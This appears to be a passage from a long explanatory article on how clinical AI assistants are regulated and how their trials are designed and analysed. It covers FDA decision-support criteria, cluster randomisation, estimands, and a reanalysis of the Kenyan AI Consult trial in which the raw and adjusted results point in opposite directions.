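1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
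2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on them.

Small changes in the data a tool analyses can change whether it meets the first criterion. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. An assistant that analysed those readings to recommend insulin doses would therefore fail the criterion.

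The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the previous guidance, from 2022, had argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA gives pairs of examples to show how far the new policy goes:

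| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
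| Estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

Urgency matters because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The FDA considers a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A ward alert that warns of rapid deterioration would therefore probably count as a device. The invented vancomycin assistant is harder to classify because it recommends one dose where a clinician might reasonably choose among several.

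In the radiology example, the software remains a device if it bases its diagnosis on information that cannot be verified as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. Assistants built on large language models may also have trouble with this verification, because their advice is often hard to trace to any source.

For software outside the device rules, the FDA comes closest to asking for trial evidence in its advice on the fourth criterion. It recommends that developers describe the clinical studies they used to validate the software, so clinicians can judge how well it might work for their patients. It doesn't specify the studies' design, estimand or analysis. A developer could presumably describe a study of accuracy on old records without testing whether patients did better.

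Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that in January the FDA also withdrew its guidance adopting international principles for the clinical evaluation of medical software. The decision-support guidance issued later that month still lists the international document among the policies the agency intends to be consistent with. More changes may follow, since the commissioner, Martin Makary, announced in January that the agency was developing a new regulatory framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

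### Device rules in Europe, Britain and Kenya

EMA's covariate guideline does not cover AI assistants, because independent organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices in the European Union. EMA plans guidance on AI in clinical development, but that guidance concerns the development of medicines.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, where IIa is the second-lowest of four main risk classes. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest. Every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and justify how much clinical evidence the device needs. For class III devices, the evaluation normally includes a clinical investigation, but the investigation need not be randomised.

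The regulation comes closest to covariate adjustment in its requirements for the investigation plan. The manufacturer must describe how it will minimise bias, for example by randomisation, and manage potential confounding factors. It must also justify its statistical approach. A good plan could meet these requirements with a prespecified estimand and an adjusted analysis, but a plan that compares raw percentages could meet them too.

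Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are still based on the older EU directives. They also require manufacturers to support their claims with a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies of equivalent devices as well as new investigations. None of the American, EU or British device rules generally requires a randomised trial, an estimand or covariate adjustment for AI tools.

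Some tools are not subject to device rules. Kenya's regulator held that AI Consult, the assistant tested in Penda Health's clinics, was outside its scope, so no device regulator required a trial. The company and the researchers still tested it in a randomised trial of more than 9,000 patients.

### What journals ask authors to report

Journals can influence how trials are reported even when regulators don't oversee them, since most researchers want to publish. CONSORT 2025 has a 30-item checklist and a long document explaining it. The document also explains estimands, but the group that developed CONSORT 2025 did not reach consensus on requiring authors to report them.

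The checklist nevertheless covers much of what an estimand contains. Authors must describe who was eligible, the treatments compared and the outcomes. They must also report the statistical methods, who was included in each analysis, how they handled missing data, and the estimated effect on each main outcome with its precision. A careful reader can often work out the estimand from these details.

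Under CONSORT 2025, authors who adjust for covariates should report which ones they used and whether they had planned the adjustment, but the guideline doesn't require adjustment. Authors can also meet the checklist without saying how they handled intercurrent events, such as a clinician switching the assistant off, or whether an odds ratio is marginal or conditional.

Two extensions from 2020 deal specifically with AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for trial reports, and SPIRIT-AI adds 15 for protocols. Their authors built them on the versions of the general checklists from 2010 and 2013, so neither takes account of the 2025 revisions. Most of the new items concern the software and its use:

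- the version of the algorithm
- how researchers selected the input data and dealt with data that were poor or missing
- what expertise users needed
- what the software's output was, and how it contributed to decisions
- whether others can obtain the software or its code

These details help define the treatment. Input data can also affect who is in the trial population, and both extensions call for eligibility criteria for the data as well as the patients. If a trial excludes patients whose records are too incomplete for the software, its result may not apply to a hospital with less complete records.

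The extensions add only one item about analysis. SPIRIT-AI asks researchers to state how they plan to identify and analyse the software's performance errors, and CONSORT-AI asks them to report what they found. Both ask researchers who don't do this analysis to explain why. The analysis helps readers understand how a tool might harm patients, but it doesn't estimate the treatment effect. Neither extension adds anything on estimands, covariate adjustment or clinicians who ignore the software's advice.

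A trial of the vancomycin assistant could therefore satisfy both CONSORT 2025 and CONSORT-AI with an unadjusted risk ratio and risk difference, even if its researchers had recorded every patient's kidney function on arrival. They would have to report the software's version and its errors, but they would not have to explain why they hadn't adjusted for kidney function, their best predictor.

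## What changes when clinicians, not patients, are randomised?

The FDA's guidance on covariate adjustment does not cover trials that randomise clinicians. This design often suits AI assistants, though, because doctors can't forget the advice they saw for earlier patients. For that reason, Agweyu and colleagues kept each Kenyan clinical officer in one arm throughout their trial of AI Consult. In an earlier study of the tool, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) also assigned clinicians, with 106 clinicians and about 40,000 visits.

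Statisticians call this carry-over "contamination". In the invented vancomycin trial, the risk of kidney injury or death is 15% without the dosing assistant and 10% with it. If doctors remembered enough of its advice to bring the control group's risk down to 13%, the trial would measure a benefit of 3 percentage points instead of 5. It would then need about 2.8 times as many patients to detect the benefit, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference (5²/3² = 2.8). Randomising doctors avoids most of this problem but has other drawbacks.

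### Why 400 patients can be worth 205

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. One doctor may order kidney tests more promptly than another, or work on a ward with sicker patients. Once a trial has followed 19 patients of one doctor, a twentieth adds less information than a patient of a different doctor would.

The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians, and it is 0 if the choice of clinician makes no difference and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome. With m patients per clinician, the variance of the estimated effect is larger than in a trial that randomises patients by a factor called the design effect:

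design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Suppose the vancomycin trial had randomised 20 doctors with 20 patients each, and the ICC was 0.05. The design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 400 patients would provide as much information as 400/1.95 ≈ 205 patients randomised individually. The standard error would rise from 3.3 to 4.6 points, and the confidence interval would widen from (−11.5, +1.5) to (−14.0, +4.0) points. Ignoring the clustering would still give the narrower interval, and would produce false positives too often.

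Adding more patients per clinician helps less and less, as the next table shows for two values of the ICC.

| Patients per clinician | Worth, if the ICC is 0.0056 | Worth, if the ICC is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 independent patients | 10 |
| 90 | 60 | 17 |
| 500 | 131 | 19 |
| No limit | 178 | 20 |

The last row is 1/ICC, the upper limit on each doctor's effective sample size. With an ICC of 0.05, a doctor's patients count for at most 20 independent patients, however many the doctor treats.

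The Kenyan trial's plan implies the smaller ICC. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, and 0.5/89 = 0.0056. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. By the usual formula, this requires about 4,630 patients if they are randomised individually. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 6,950, and allowing for 10% of patients to be lost gives about 7,700. They aimed for 9,000, which left some room for error. Their article does not report the ICC in the trial's own data, so readers can't check whether 1.5 was about right.

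A design effect of 1.5 means recruiting 50% more patients, which is a fairly modest increase. Randomising patients instead would have required the same number if contamination had removed 18% of the tool's effect, and more if it had removed a larger share.

### When there are few units to randomise

A trial that randomises 20 doctors has only 20 randomised units, however many patients the doctors treat, so large chance imbalances are common. If six of the 20 doctors work on the kidney ward, there is about a one in seven chance that at least five of them end up in the same arm. A trial that randomised 400 patients individually would practically never split 120 kidney patients as unevenly as 100 to 20.

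The usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, 1.96, is also too small when there are few clusters. Hemming, Hall and colleagues (2025) call for small-sample corrections in trials with fewer than about 40 clusters in their practical BMJ guide, *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials*. One correction takes the multiplier from a t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus two, minus one more for each covariate that describes the cluster rather than the patient. With 20 doctors and no such covariates, the multiplier is 2.10, and the vancomycin interval widens again, to between −14.7 and +4.7 points. With ten such covariates, the multiplier would be 2.31. Covariates that describe individual patients, such as kidney function, do not reduce these degrees of freedom.

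### Patients who enrol after the draw

In an ordinary trial, patients join before anyone knows which arm they will be in. When clinicians are randomised instead, most patients join after randomisation, and the staff who enrol them may already know which clinicians have the AI. Those staff could then recruit different kinds of patient in the two arms, even without meaning to.

Suppose reduced kidney function triples the risk of a bad outcome from 10% to 30%, as in the vancomycin example. If 25% of the patients enrolled by control doctors have reduced function, but only 15% of those enrolled by doctors with the assistant do, the expected risk is 15% in the control group and 13% in the assistant group, even if the assistant has no effect. This difference is a bias, so unlike a chance imbalance, it doesn't shrink as the trial enrols more patients. Hemming and colleagues warn that in extreme cases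 this bias makes a cluster-randomised trial more like an observational study.

Covariate adjustment can therefore remove bias here as well as improve precision, provided that researchers have recorded the characteristics that influenced enrolment. Adjusting for kidney function would correct the two-point difference above, but adjustment would not help if staff had steered patients by how unwell they looked and nobody had recorded that. Hemming and colleagues add that full correction also depends on assumptions that researchers usually cannot test, such as the treatment working equally well in people who were recruited and those who were not.

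### The advice in the BMJ's guide

Much of the guide's advice matches the advice for ordinary trials, but several recommendations are specific to clusters or matter more there.

- If the randomisation balanced the arms on some characteristic, such as the region or size of a hospital, adjust for it. In a trial with few clusters this can be worth about 15 percentage points of power, yet most cluster-randomised trials don't do it.
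- Consider covariates that predict who enrols and whose outcome goes missing, as well as those that predict the outcome.
- If unblinded staff recruit patients after randomisation, consider making the adjusted analysis the primary one.
- Use few cluster-level covariates, because each costs a degree of freedom.
- Consider adjusting for the cluster's average as well as the patient's own value. A patient's age and the average age of a doctor's patients carry different information.
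- Let the intended effect guide the choice of method, since the common methods estimate different effects.

The guide applies this advice to GBS2, a trial in 20 British maternity units of a rapid test for group B streptococcus, a bacterium that mothers can pass to their babies. Staff already knew their unit's allocation when they identified eligible women. The plan adjusted for the four risk factors that made women eligible and for the three unit-level factors used in the randomisation, which left 20 − 2 − 3 = 15 degrees of freedom. Spontaneous delivery turned out to be somewhat unbalanced, so a sensitivity analysis also adjusted for it and gave very similar results. Hemming and colleagues decided against adding the averages for each unit because 20 units were too few.

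In a trial of an AI assistant, a hospital could randomise doctors with the arms balanced by ward, then adjust in the analysis for ward and for each patient's risk score on admission.

### Four odds ratios from one trial

*Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2023) shows that defining the estimand in a cluster-randomised trial also requires two choices that an ordinary trial does not.

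One choice is between a marginal effect, which statisticians often call population-average in this setting, and a cluster-specific effect, which compares the treatments within each clinician's patients and then averages the comparisons. This is the same distinction as between marginal and conditional effects, with the clinician as the covariate. The two effects therefore agree for risk differences but usually not for odds ratios.

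The other choice is whether to weight patients or clinicians equally. If one clinician sees 180 patients and another sees 20, an average over patients gives the first clinician nine times the weight of the second, while an average over clinicians gives them the same weight. The choice matters when outcomes or benefits depend on how many patients a clinician sees, which statisticians call informative cluster size. This is plausible with an AI assistant because a busy clinician has less time to read its advice.

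Suppose half of a hospital's doctors have 180 patients each and the other half have 20 each. A diagnostic assistant lowers the rate of missed diagnoses from 40% to 36% among the busier doctors' patients and from 20% to 8% among the other doctors' patients.

| | Every patient counts equally | Every doctor counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal odds ratio | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Cluster-specific odds ratio | 0.77 | 0.54 |
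| Risk difference | −4.8 points | −8.0 points |

All six numbers are correct. A hospital that wants to know how many missed diagnoses the tool would prevent needs the left-hand column, which gives 48 per 1,000 patients. The right-hand column shows how much the tool helps an average doctor, which might interest someone who trains doctors. A hospital that multiplied that column's 8.0 points by its number of patients would greatly overestimate how many missed diagnoses the tool would prevent.

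The choice of estimand can affect a trial's conclusions. When Kahan and colleagues reanalysed a published trial, one estimand gave an odds ratio of 1.38 (p = 0.17) and another gave 1.83 (p = 0.03). A reader who relied on statistical significance would have found an effect only in the second analysis.

Researchers often make these choices unintentionally when they pick a method. A mixed model, which gives each cluster its own random shift in risk, estimates a cluster-specific odds ratio, while generalised estimating equations estimate a marginal one. Hemming and colleagues report that mixed models are almost ten times as common, although a policymaker would usually want the marginal effect.

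An unweighted comparison of clinicians' averages, another commonly recommended analysis, counts every clinician equally. Mixed models can use weights between those that count clinicians equally and those that count patients equally. In their simplest linear form, they weight a clinician with m patients by roughly m/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC). With an ICC of 0.05, the busy doctors in the example get 64% of the weight, compared with 90% if patients count equally and 50% if doctors do. The estimated risk difference would be about −6.9 points, which matches neither effect in the table.

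### The Kenyan trial

The trial of AI Consult ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial's statistician randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to an electronic record with GPT-4o's guidance and 51 to the same record without it. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two family physicians, who did not know whether the officer had the AI, then judged whether each reported event counted as treatment failure, with a third to settle disagreements.

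The main analysis was a mixed logistic regression with random effects for the clinical officer and the clinic. Another model added the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience. The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model that let the tool's effect vary between clinics. The raw effects in the table below come from the published counts, and their intervals assume the planned design effect of 1.5.

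| Analysis of treatment failure | Effect of AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, raw counts | 1.08 | 0.76 to 1.52 |
| Odds ratio, adjusted for officer and clinic | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Odds ratio, with further covariates | 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.03 |
| Odds ratio, Bayesian model | 0.76 | 0.50 to 1.12 |
| Risk difference, raw counts | 1.5 more per 1,000 | 6 fewer to 9 more |
| Risk difference, modelled | 5 fewer per 1,000 | 13 fewer to 1 more |

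Every interval is compatible with no effect, so the trial does not show that the tool prevents or causes treatment failure. It does count against a very large benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and the lower limit of the main interval is just above an odds ratio of 0.50.

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a much larger effect than they estimated, which they give as one reason for the trial's limited precision. They also cite a lower event rate than anticipated, but this is a weaker explanation because the observed rate in the control group was 2.0% and their sample-size calculation had assumed 2%.

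The same 9,347 patients had slightly more failures with AI Consult in the raw counts but about a quarter fewer after adjustment, and this reversal needs explaining. Adjustment moved the log odds ratio by about twice the standard error of the adjusted estimate, a change large enough to determine whether someone glancing at the paper thinks the tool probably helps.

### Why did the direction change?

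Non-collapsibility can't turn a constant conditional odds ratio of 0.77 into a marginal odds ratio of 1.08, and it has almost no effect when the outcome is this rare. The risk differences, which are collapsible, also changed direction.

The officers' random effects can't correct for one arm having better officers than the other. Separating an officer's skill from the tool's effect would require data on the same officer with and without the tool, and no officer worked in both arms. The random effects mainly widen the interval and change how much weight each officer gets.

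That change of weight could matter if officers with many patients had different failure rates from the rest, but it looks much too weak to explain the reversal by itself. Suppose half of the officers with AI Consult saw 150 patients each and half saw 30. At the planned ICC, the busy officers' share of the weight would fall from 83% to 76%. For this shift to bring the AI group's failure rate down from 2.2% to the 1.6% implied by an odds ratio of 0.77, the quiet officers would need a failure rate below zero. A much higher ICC would make the weighting matter more, but it would also mean that failure rates varied enormously between officers.

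The mix of clinics is the most likely explanation. The article describes randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight and does not mention balancing the arms within each clinic. Most patients at Zimmerman were in the AI group. The split was also uneven at Pipeline, which had 585 control patients and 90 with AI Consult, and at Kawangware, which had 24 and 329.

Such splits are normal when there are few officers per clinic. The trial averaged six or seven, and if six officers each have an even chance of getting the AI, about one clinic in five will have at least five of them in the same arm. The two arms are well matched on age, sex and diagnosis in the baseline table, so a reader who skipped the list of clinics could easily miss the imbalance.

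This would matter only if treatment failure rates differed between clinics. To see how large the difference would have to be, we can divide the clinics into the eight with more patients in the AI arm than in the control arm and the eight with fewer. The patient numbers and total failures below are real, but we invented the split of failures between the two sets of clinics.

| | Failures without AI Consult | Failures with AI Consult | Odds ratio |
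|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with more AI patients | 51 of 1,511 (3.4%) | 87 of 3,291 (2.6%) | 0.78 |
| Eight other clinics | 43 of 3,143 (1.4%) | 15 of 1,402 (1.1%) | 0.78 |
| All clinics | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 1.08 |

The tool lowers the odds of failure by 22% in both sets of clinics. The AI group still has more failures overall because 70% of its patients attended the higher-risk clinics, compared with 32% of the control group. This is Simpson's paradox, which also appeared in the Newcastle study of smokers.

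The invented failure rates differ by a factor of about 2.5 between the two sets of clinics. That seems possible, because one neighbourhood may have sicker patients, or patients who are more likely to come back when symptoms persist, and returning with unresolved symptoms counts as failure. It is less convincing to attribute the difference to Zimmerman alone, because its failure rate without the AI would have to be about 7%, against 1.6% everywhere else.

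Adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis and the other added patient covariates moved the odds ratio only from 0.77 to 0.72, so they explain little of the reversal. Including diagnosis could also bias the 0.72 estimate, because it is not a true baseline covariate. Officers recorded the diagnosis during the visit, when those in the AI arm already had the tool, and the tool changed how appropriate the recorded diagnoses were.

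Adjusting for clinic makes the result rely more on comparisons between officers in the same clinic. Those comparisons are fair if officers with and without the AI saw similar patients. Patients did not know which officers had the AI, which makes this more likely, but the article does not describe how clinics decided which officer each patient saw. If reception staff tended to send difficult cases to particular officers, both the raw and adjusted figures could be biased.

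### What the published record settles

According to the trial's article, the main model included clinic and officer. The article doesn't give the number of failures for each clinic or officer, which we would need to confirm that the mix of clinics caused the reversal. The four supplementary tables it cites cover the officers' characteristics, the patients in the satisfaction survey and the cost of treatment.

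The article includes estimates for each clinic, and 14 of the 16 favour AI Consult. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the Bayesian model pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall result. The estimates would therefore tend to agree even if the clinics' own data did not. The article also reports that the tool's effect varied little between clinics, but this does not show whether failure was more common in some clinics than others.

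The article also does not state whether the researchers chose the two adjusted models before seeing the results. Readers can check the protocol and statistical analysis plan, which the researchers have deposited in a public repository. PATH, the global health organisation that sponsored the trial, summarised the March 2025 protocol in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). The summary lists the outcomes and the follow-up calls but does not mention clustering or adjustment.

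Public accounts have tended to give only one of the two results. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the AI group had more failures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0% without the adjusted odds ratio. Neither mentions the reversal, and no published comment on it seems to have appeared by December 2026.

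A table of failures by clinic and arm, containing 32 numbers, would largely settle the question. Anyone could then compare the arms within each clinic and combine the results without a mixed model. This would also be a stricter test, because a random effect for clinic adjusts only partly for differences between clinics. If the mix of clinics is responsible, a within-clinic comparison could give an odds ratio even lower than 0.77. The researchers have promised to deposit de-identified data and replication code within 12 months of publication, by June 2027.

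Until then, the adjusted estimate is probably the better guide, since clinic is a baseline characteristic and the arms were badly unbalanced on it. But the evidence for a benefit depends heavily on that adjustment, and the article should have shown why it made such a difference.

### The patients left out

Of 10,591 eligible patients who consented, 9,347 were in the main analysis. Most of the others drop out of the flow chart before the split into arms: 570 saw an officer who had not consented to the trial, 306 saw officers from both arms, and 13 had no matching electronic record. Another 254 drop out after the split, 130 in the AI group and 124 in the control group.

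The article is inconsistent about those 254 patients. The flow chart lists them as having seen more than one officer from the same arm, but the results section gives possible misclassification of exposure or allocation as the reason for excluding them. That reason is hard to follow, because a patient who saw two officers with AI Consult was clearly in the AI group. Such a patient does pose a problem for the model, which has to assign each patient to one officer. The article also states in its methods section that the intention-to-treat analysis kept patients whose officer belonged to a different arm from the one recorded, whereas the flow chart excludes patients seen by officers from both arms.

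Excluding the 254 patients who saw a second officer cannot explain the reversal, because the raw and adjusted results come from the same 9,347 patients. It could still have biased both results. Patients who need a second officer may be sicker than average, and the tool might affect how often an officer asks a colleague for help. It is reassuring that similar numbers were excluded from the two arms. To make the raw failure rates equal, the 254 would have had to include about ten failures in the control group and three in the AI group, whereas a 2% failure rate would give two or three in each.

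Missing outcomes are a slightly bigger concern. The researchers could not follow up 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, and they analysed only patients with a known outcome. These 90 unknown outcomes could matter because the trial had only 196 failures, even though 1% is a small amount of missing data by the BMJ guide's standards. If every missing control patient had failed and no missing AI patient had, the raw odds ratio would be 0.81. In the opposite case it would be 1.73. Both extremes are very unlikely, but they show that a trial of 9,347 patients can provide little information when so few have the outcome.

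### Better notes

The arms differed most clearly in the officers' notes. The panel of family physicians graded 2,000 visits, and officers with AI Consult got higher ratings on all three questions.

| What the panel rated | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

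These are cluster-specific odds ratios for ratings on a five-point scale, so an odds ratio of 1.74 does not mean that appropriate diagnoses were 74% more common. High ratings, unlike treatment failures, are not rare, so non-collapsibility matters more here. If officers differed much in how well they wrote notes, the corresponding marginal odds ratios would be closer to 1. A difference in the percentage of notes rated appropriate would be easier for a clinic to use.

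The ratings are good evidence that the notes improved. Agweyu and colleagues also regard them as strong evidence of better care, but the panel judged care through those notes, and the software let officers copy GPT-4o's suggestions into them. A fuller note can make the same decision look better justified, and some of the higher ratings may reflect text that the model wrote. Most of the more direct measures of care, including correct antibiotic use for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition, showed no clear difference. Those comparisons were often small, and the antibiotic result was based on only 315 patients.

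One difference that did not depend on the panel was in antibiotic costs, which were about 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult. The model cost 4 cents per patient to run. The researchers had not planned the antibiotic cost analysis in advance, and they did not correct for testing many outcomes.

### How large would the next trial have to be?

PATH commissioned two outside academics to work out what would be needed to study serious events such as hospitalisation and death. Their simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in these rare events would require more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR the number was about 139,000.

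NPR presents that figure in a passage about treatment failure, but it fits the rarer events better. A trial would need about 40,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 for treatment failure, using the standard formula with a design effect of 1.5. Detecting the same odds ratio for hospitalisation or death, which affected fewer than four patients in 1,000, would take about 144,000 patients even before allowing for clustering.

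Penda could not have reached the smaller target, an odds ratio of 0.77, by running the trial for longer with the same 103 officers. Detecting that effect takes about 26,700 independent patients. At the planned ICC, each officer provides at most as much information as 178 independent patients, however many patients the officer sees, so 103 officers provide at most as much as about 18,300. The next trial would need about 440 officers with 90 patients each, and it should randomise them separately within each clinic so that the two arms have a similar mix of clinics.

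## What is being estimated when clinicians ignore the AI or grow used to it?

Even a trial with 440 clinical officers would estimate the effect of giving officers AI Consult, not the effect of following its advice. Officers in the Kenyan trial often did not follow the advice in full. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking their pills. But ignoring an AI assistant's advice is sometimes the right decision, and clinicians may become more or less willing to follow it with experience.

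### What can happen after randomisation

The table lists the main intercurrent events in trials of AI assistants, with what Agweyu and colleagues report about each.

| Event | In the Kenyan trial |
|---|---|
| The clinician never opens the tool | Guidance appeared automatically, so officers had nothing to open |
| The clinician overrides the advice | Officers did not follow 23% of the red alerts that a panel reviewed |
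| A control clinician uses another chatbot | Control officers kept their usual information sources, which could have included chatbots |
| A control clinician gets the tool by mistake | A configuration error led to 45 protocol violations |
| The developer updates the model | The article names a single release of GPT-4o |
| A patient sees clinicians from both arms | This happened to 306 patients, and the main analysis left them out |

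The article dates that GPT-4o release to May 2025, but enrolment began on 22 April. Either the date is wrong or the model changed early in the trial.

An unanswered follow-up call results in missing data and is not an intercurrent event. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025) explain the difference for online psychotherapy in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*. Data are missing if researchers could have collected them but didn't. But if a patient abandons the programme, the outcome after completing it does not exist.

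Whether an override departs from the treatment depends on how the trial defines the treatment. Hernán and colleagues point out that a patient who stops a drug because of serious side effects is still following a protocol that allows this. Likewise, if the treatment is "the doctor sees the recommended dose and decides", a doctor who rejects a dangerous dose is using the assistant as intended.

### Five strategies and what they assume

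ICH's addendum on estimands offers five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to the invented vancomycin assistant, they answer different questions.

| Strategy | Question | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | What happens to patients if doctors have the assistant, however they use it? | Almost none, if every outcome is known |
| Hypothetical | What would happen if doctors always opened it, or if control doctors had no chatbots? | Researchers have recorded everything that affects both the event and the outcome |
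| Composite | Does the assistant prevent a bad outcome, if the event itself counts as one? | The added event is really bad for the patient |
| While on treatment | How do patients fare until their doctor stops using the assistant? | Stopping is unrelated to prognosis, and later outcomes don't matter |
| Principal stratum | What is the effect in patients whose doctors would open it if they had it? | An unopened assistant has no effect, and control doctors cannot get it |

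The treatment policy strategy suits a hospital that is deciding whether to buy the assistant, since the hospital can't force doctors to use it well. It also compares the assistant with whatever care the control group actually received. If doctors consulted an equally good chatbot for 30% of control patients, the control risk would fall from 15% to 13.5%, and the measured benefit would fall from 5 percentage points to 3.5. That is the correct benefit for a hospital where doctors already use chatbots this much, but too low for one where they use them less.

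A developer might prefer to estimate the hypothetical effect of the AI if doctors always followed its advice. But the Kenyan panel judged 4% of the outputs behind red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so no hospital should want its doctors to obey every alert. A more realistic estimand would be the effect if doctors followed the advice unless they had a clinical reason not to.

A composite outcome works well for death, which the vancomycin trial already includes in its outcome. Adding overrides would be a mistake, because a doctor who rejected a dangerous dose and protected the patient's kidneys would count as a failure.

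The while-on-treatment strategy has an extra problem in AI trials. Doctors in the control arm have no assistant to stop using, so researchers would follow patients for less time in the AI arm than in the control arm. Hernán and colleagues object that this strategy only describes what to do with the data and leaves the treatment effect undefined.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

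Suppose doctors in the vancomycin trial opened the assistant for 160 of the 200 patients assigned to it and skipped it for the other 40 because they were deteriorating too fast. The table shows how many patients had kidney injury or died.

| | Doctor would open it (160 per arm) | Doctor would not (40 per arm) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 10 (6.25%) | 10 (25%) | 20 (10%) |
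| Without the assistant | 20 (12.5%) | 10 (25%) | 30 (15%) |

A real trial could not split the bottom row, because control doctors never get the chance to open the assistant. Researchers would see only the 30 events in total. From the data they do have, they could calculate several "effects":

- **Offering the assistant:** 10% − 15% = −5 points.
- **Using it, among patients whose doctors would open it:** −5/0.8 = −6.25 points.
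- **Patients whose doctors opened it against all control patients:** 6.25% − 15% = −8.75 points.
- **Opened against unopened within the assistant's arm:** 6.25% − 25% = −18.75 points.

The figure of −6.25 is a principal stratum effect. If the assistant has no effect when unopened, the whole difference between the arms comes from the 80% of patients whose doctors opened it, so we can divide that difference by 0.8. The calculation fails if doctors remember the assistant's advice and apply it to patients for whom they didn't open it. It also doesn't show what would happen if doctors opened the assistant for everyone, because the trial provides no information about its effect on the 40 unstable patients.

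The last two comparisons are biased because doctors opened the assistant for patients who were already at lower risk. Even if the assistant had no effect, 12.5% of the patients whose doctors opened it would have a bad outcome, compared with 15% of the control group, an apparent benefit of 2.5 percentage points.

The −6.25 is a legitimate effect, but a company should not present it as the effect of buying the assistant. A hospital with 1,000 similar patients would avoid 50 bad outcomes, not 62. The gap is larger when doctors use the tool less. If they opened it for only 10% of patients, with the same benefit in those patients, the hospital would avoid about six bad outcomes per 1,000. Dividing by the rate of use also widens the confidence interval from (−11.5, +1.5) to about (−14.3, +1.8), which still includes zero, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence.

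### What officers did with red alerts

For 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan trial, the panel of family physicians recorded whether the officer had followed the advice.

| Officer's response | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 (19.5%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 (57.3%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 (23.2%) |

The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so the panel must have disapproved of at least 521 (65%) of the 805 decisions not to follow it fully. If the panel was right, the tool could have helped more patients than it did, although officers may have had good reasons that were not in the notes.

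These percentages should not be used to convert the effect of offering AI Consult into the effect of following it. The share of officers who "used" the advice is 19.5% if only full adherence counts and 76.8% if partial adherence does too, so the converted effect could differ by a factor of about four. With the lower figure, the trial's estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients would become 26 fewer. That is more than the control group's 20 failures per 1,000, so it could be true only if the patients concerned were at unusually high risk. The percentages also cover only red alerts, while officers could have acted on yellow ones.

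Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as effectiveness under routine conditions, not efficacy under enforced use. Their "per-protocol" analysis excludes 33 control patients and nobody from the AI group, and gives the same odds ratio of 0.77. It still includes officers who ignored every alert, so it doesn't estimate the effect of following the advice, although readers might think it does.

### Should a trial ever set data aside?

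Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* that a trial's main analysis should almost never use the hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal stratum strategies, because these use events after randomisation to exclude information about randomised patients, so the groups may no longer be comparable. They recommend the treatment policy strategy, with a composite outcome for events such as death. Three of the paper's seven authors work in the FDA's Office of Biostatistics.

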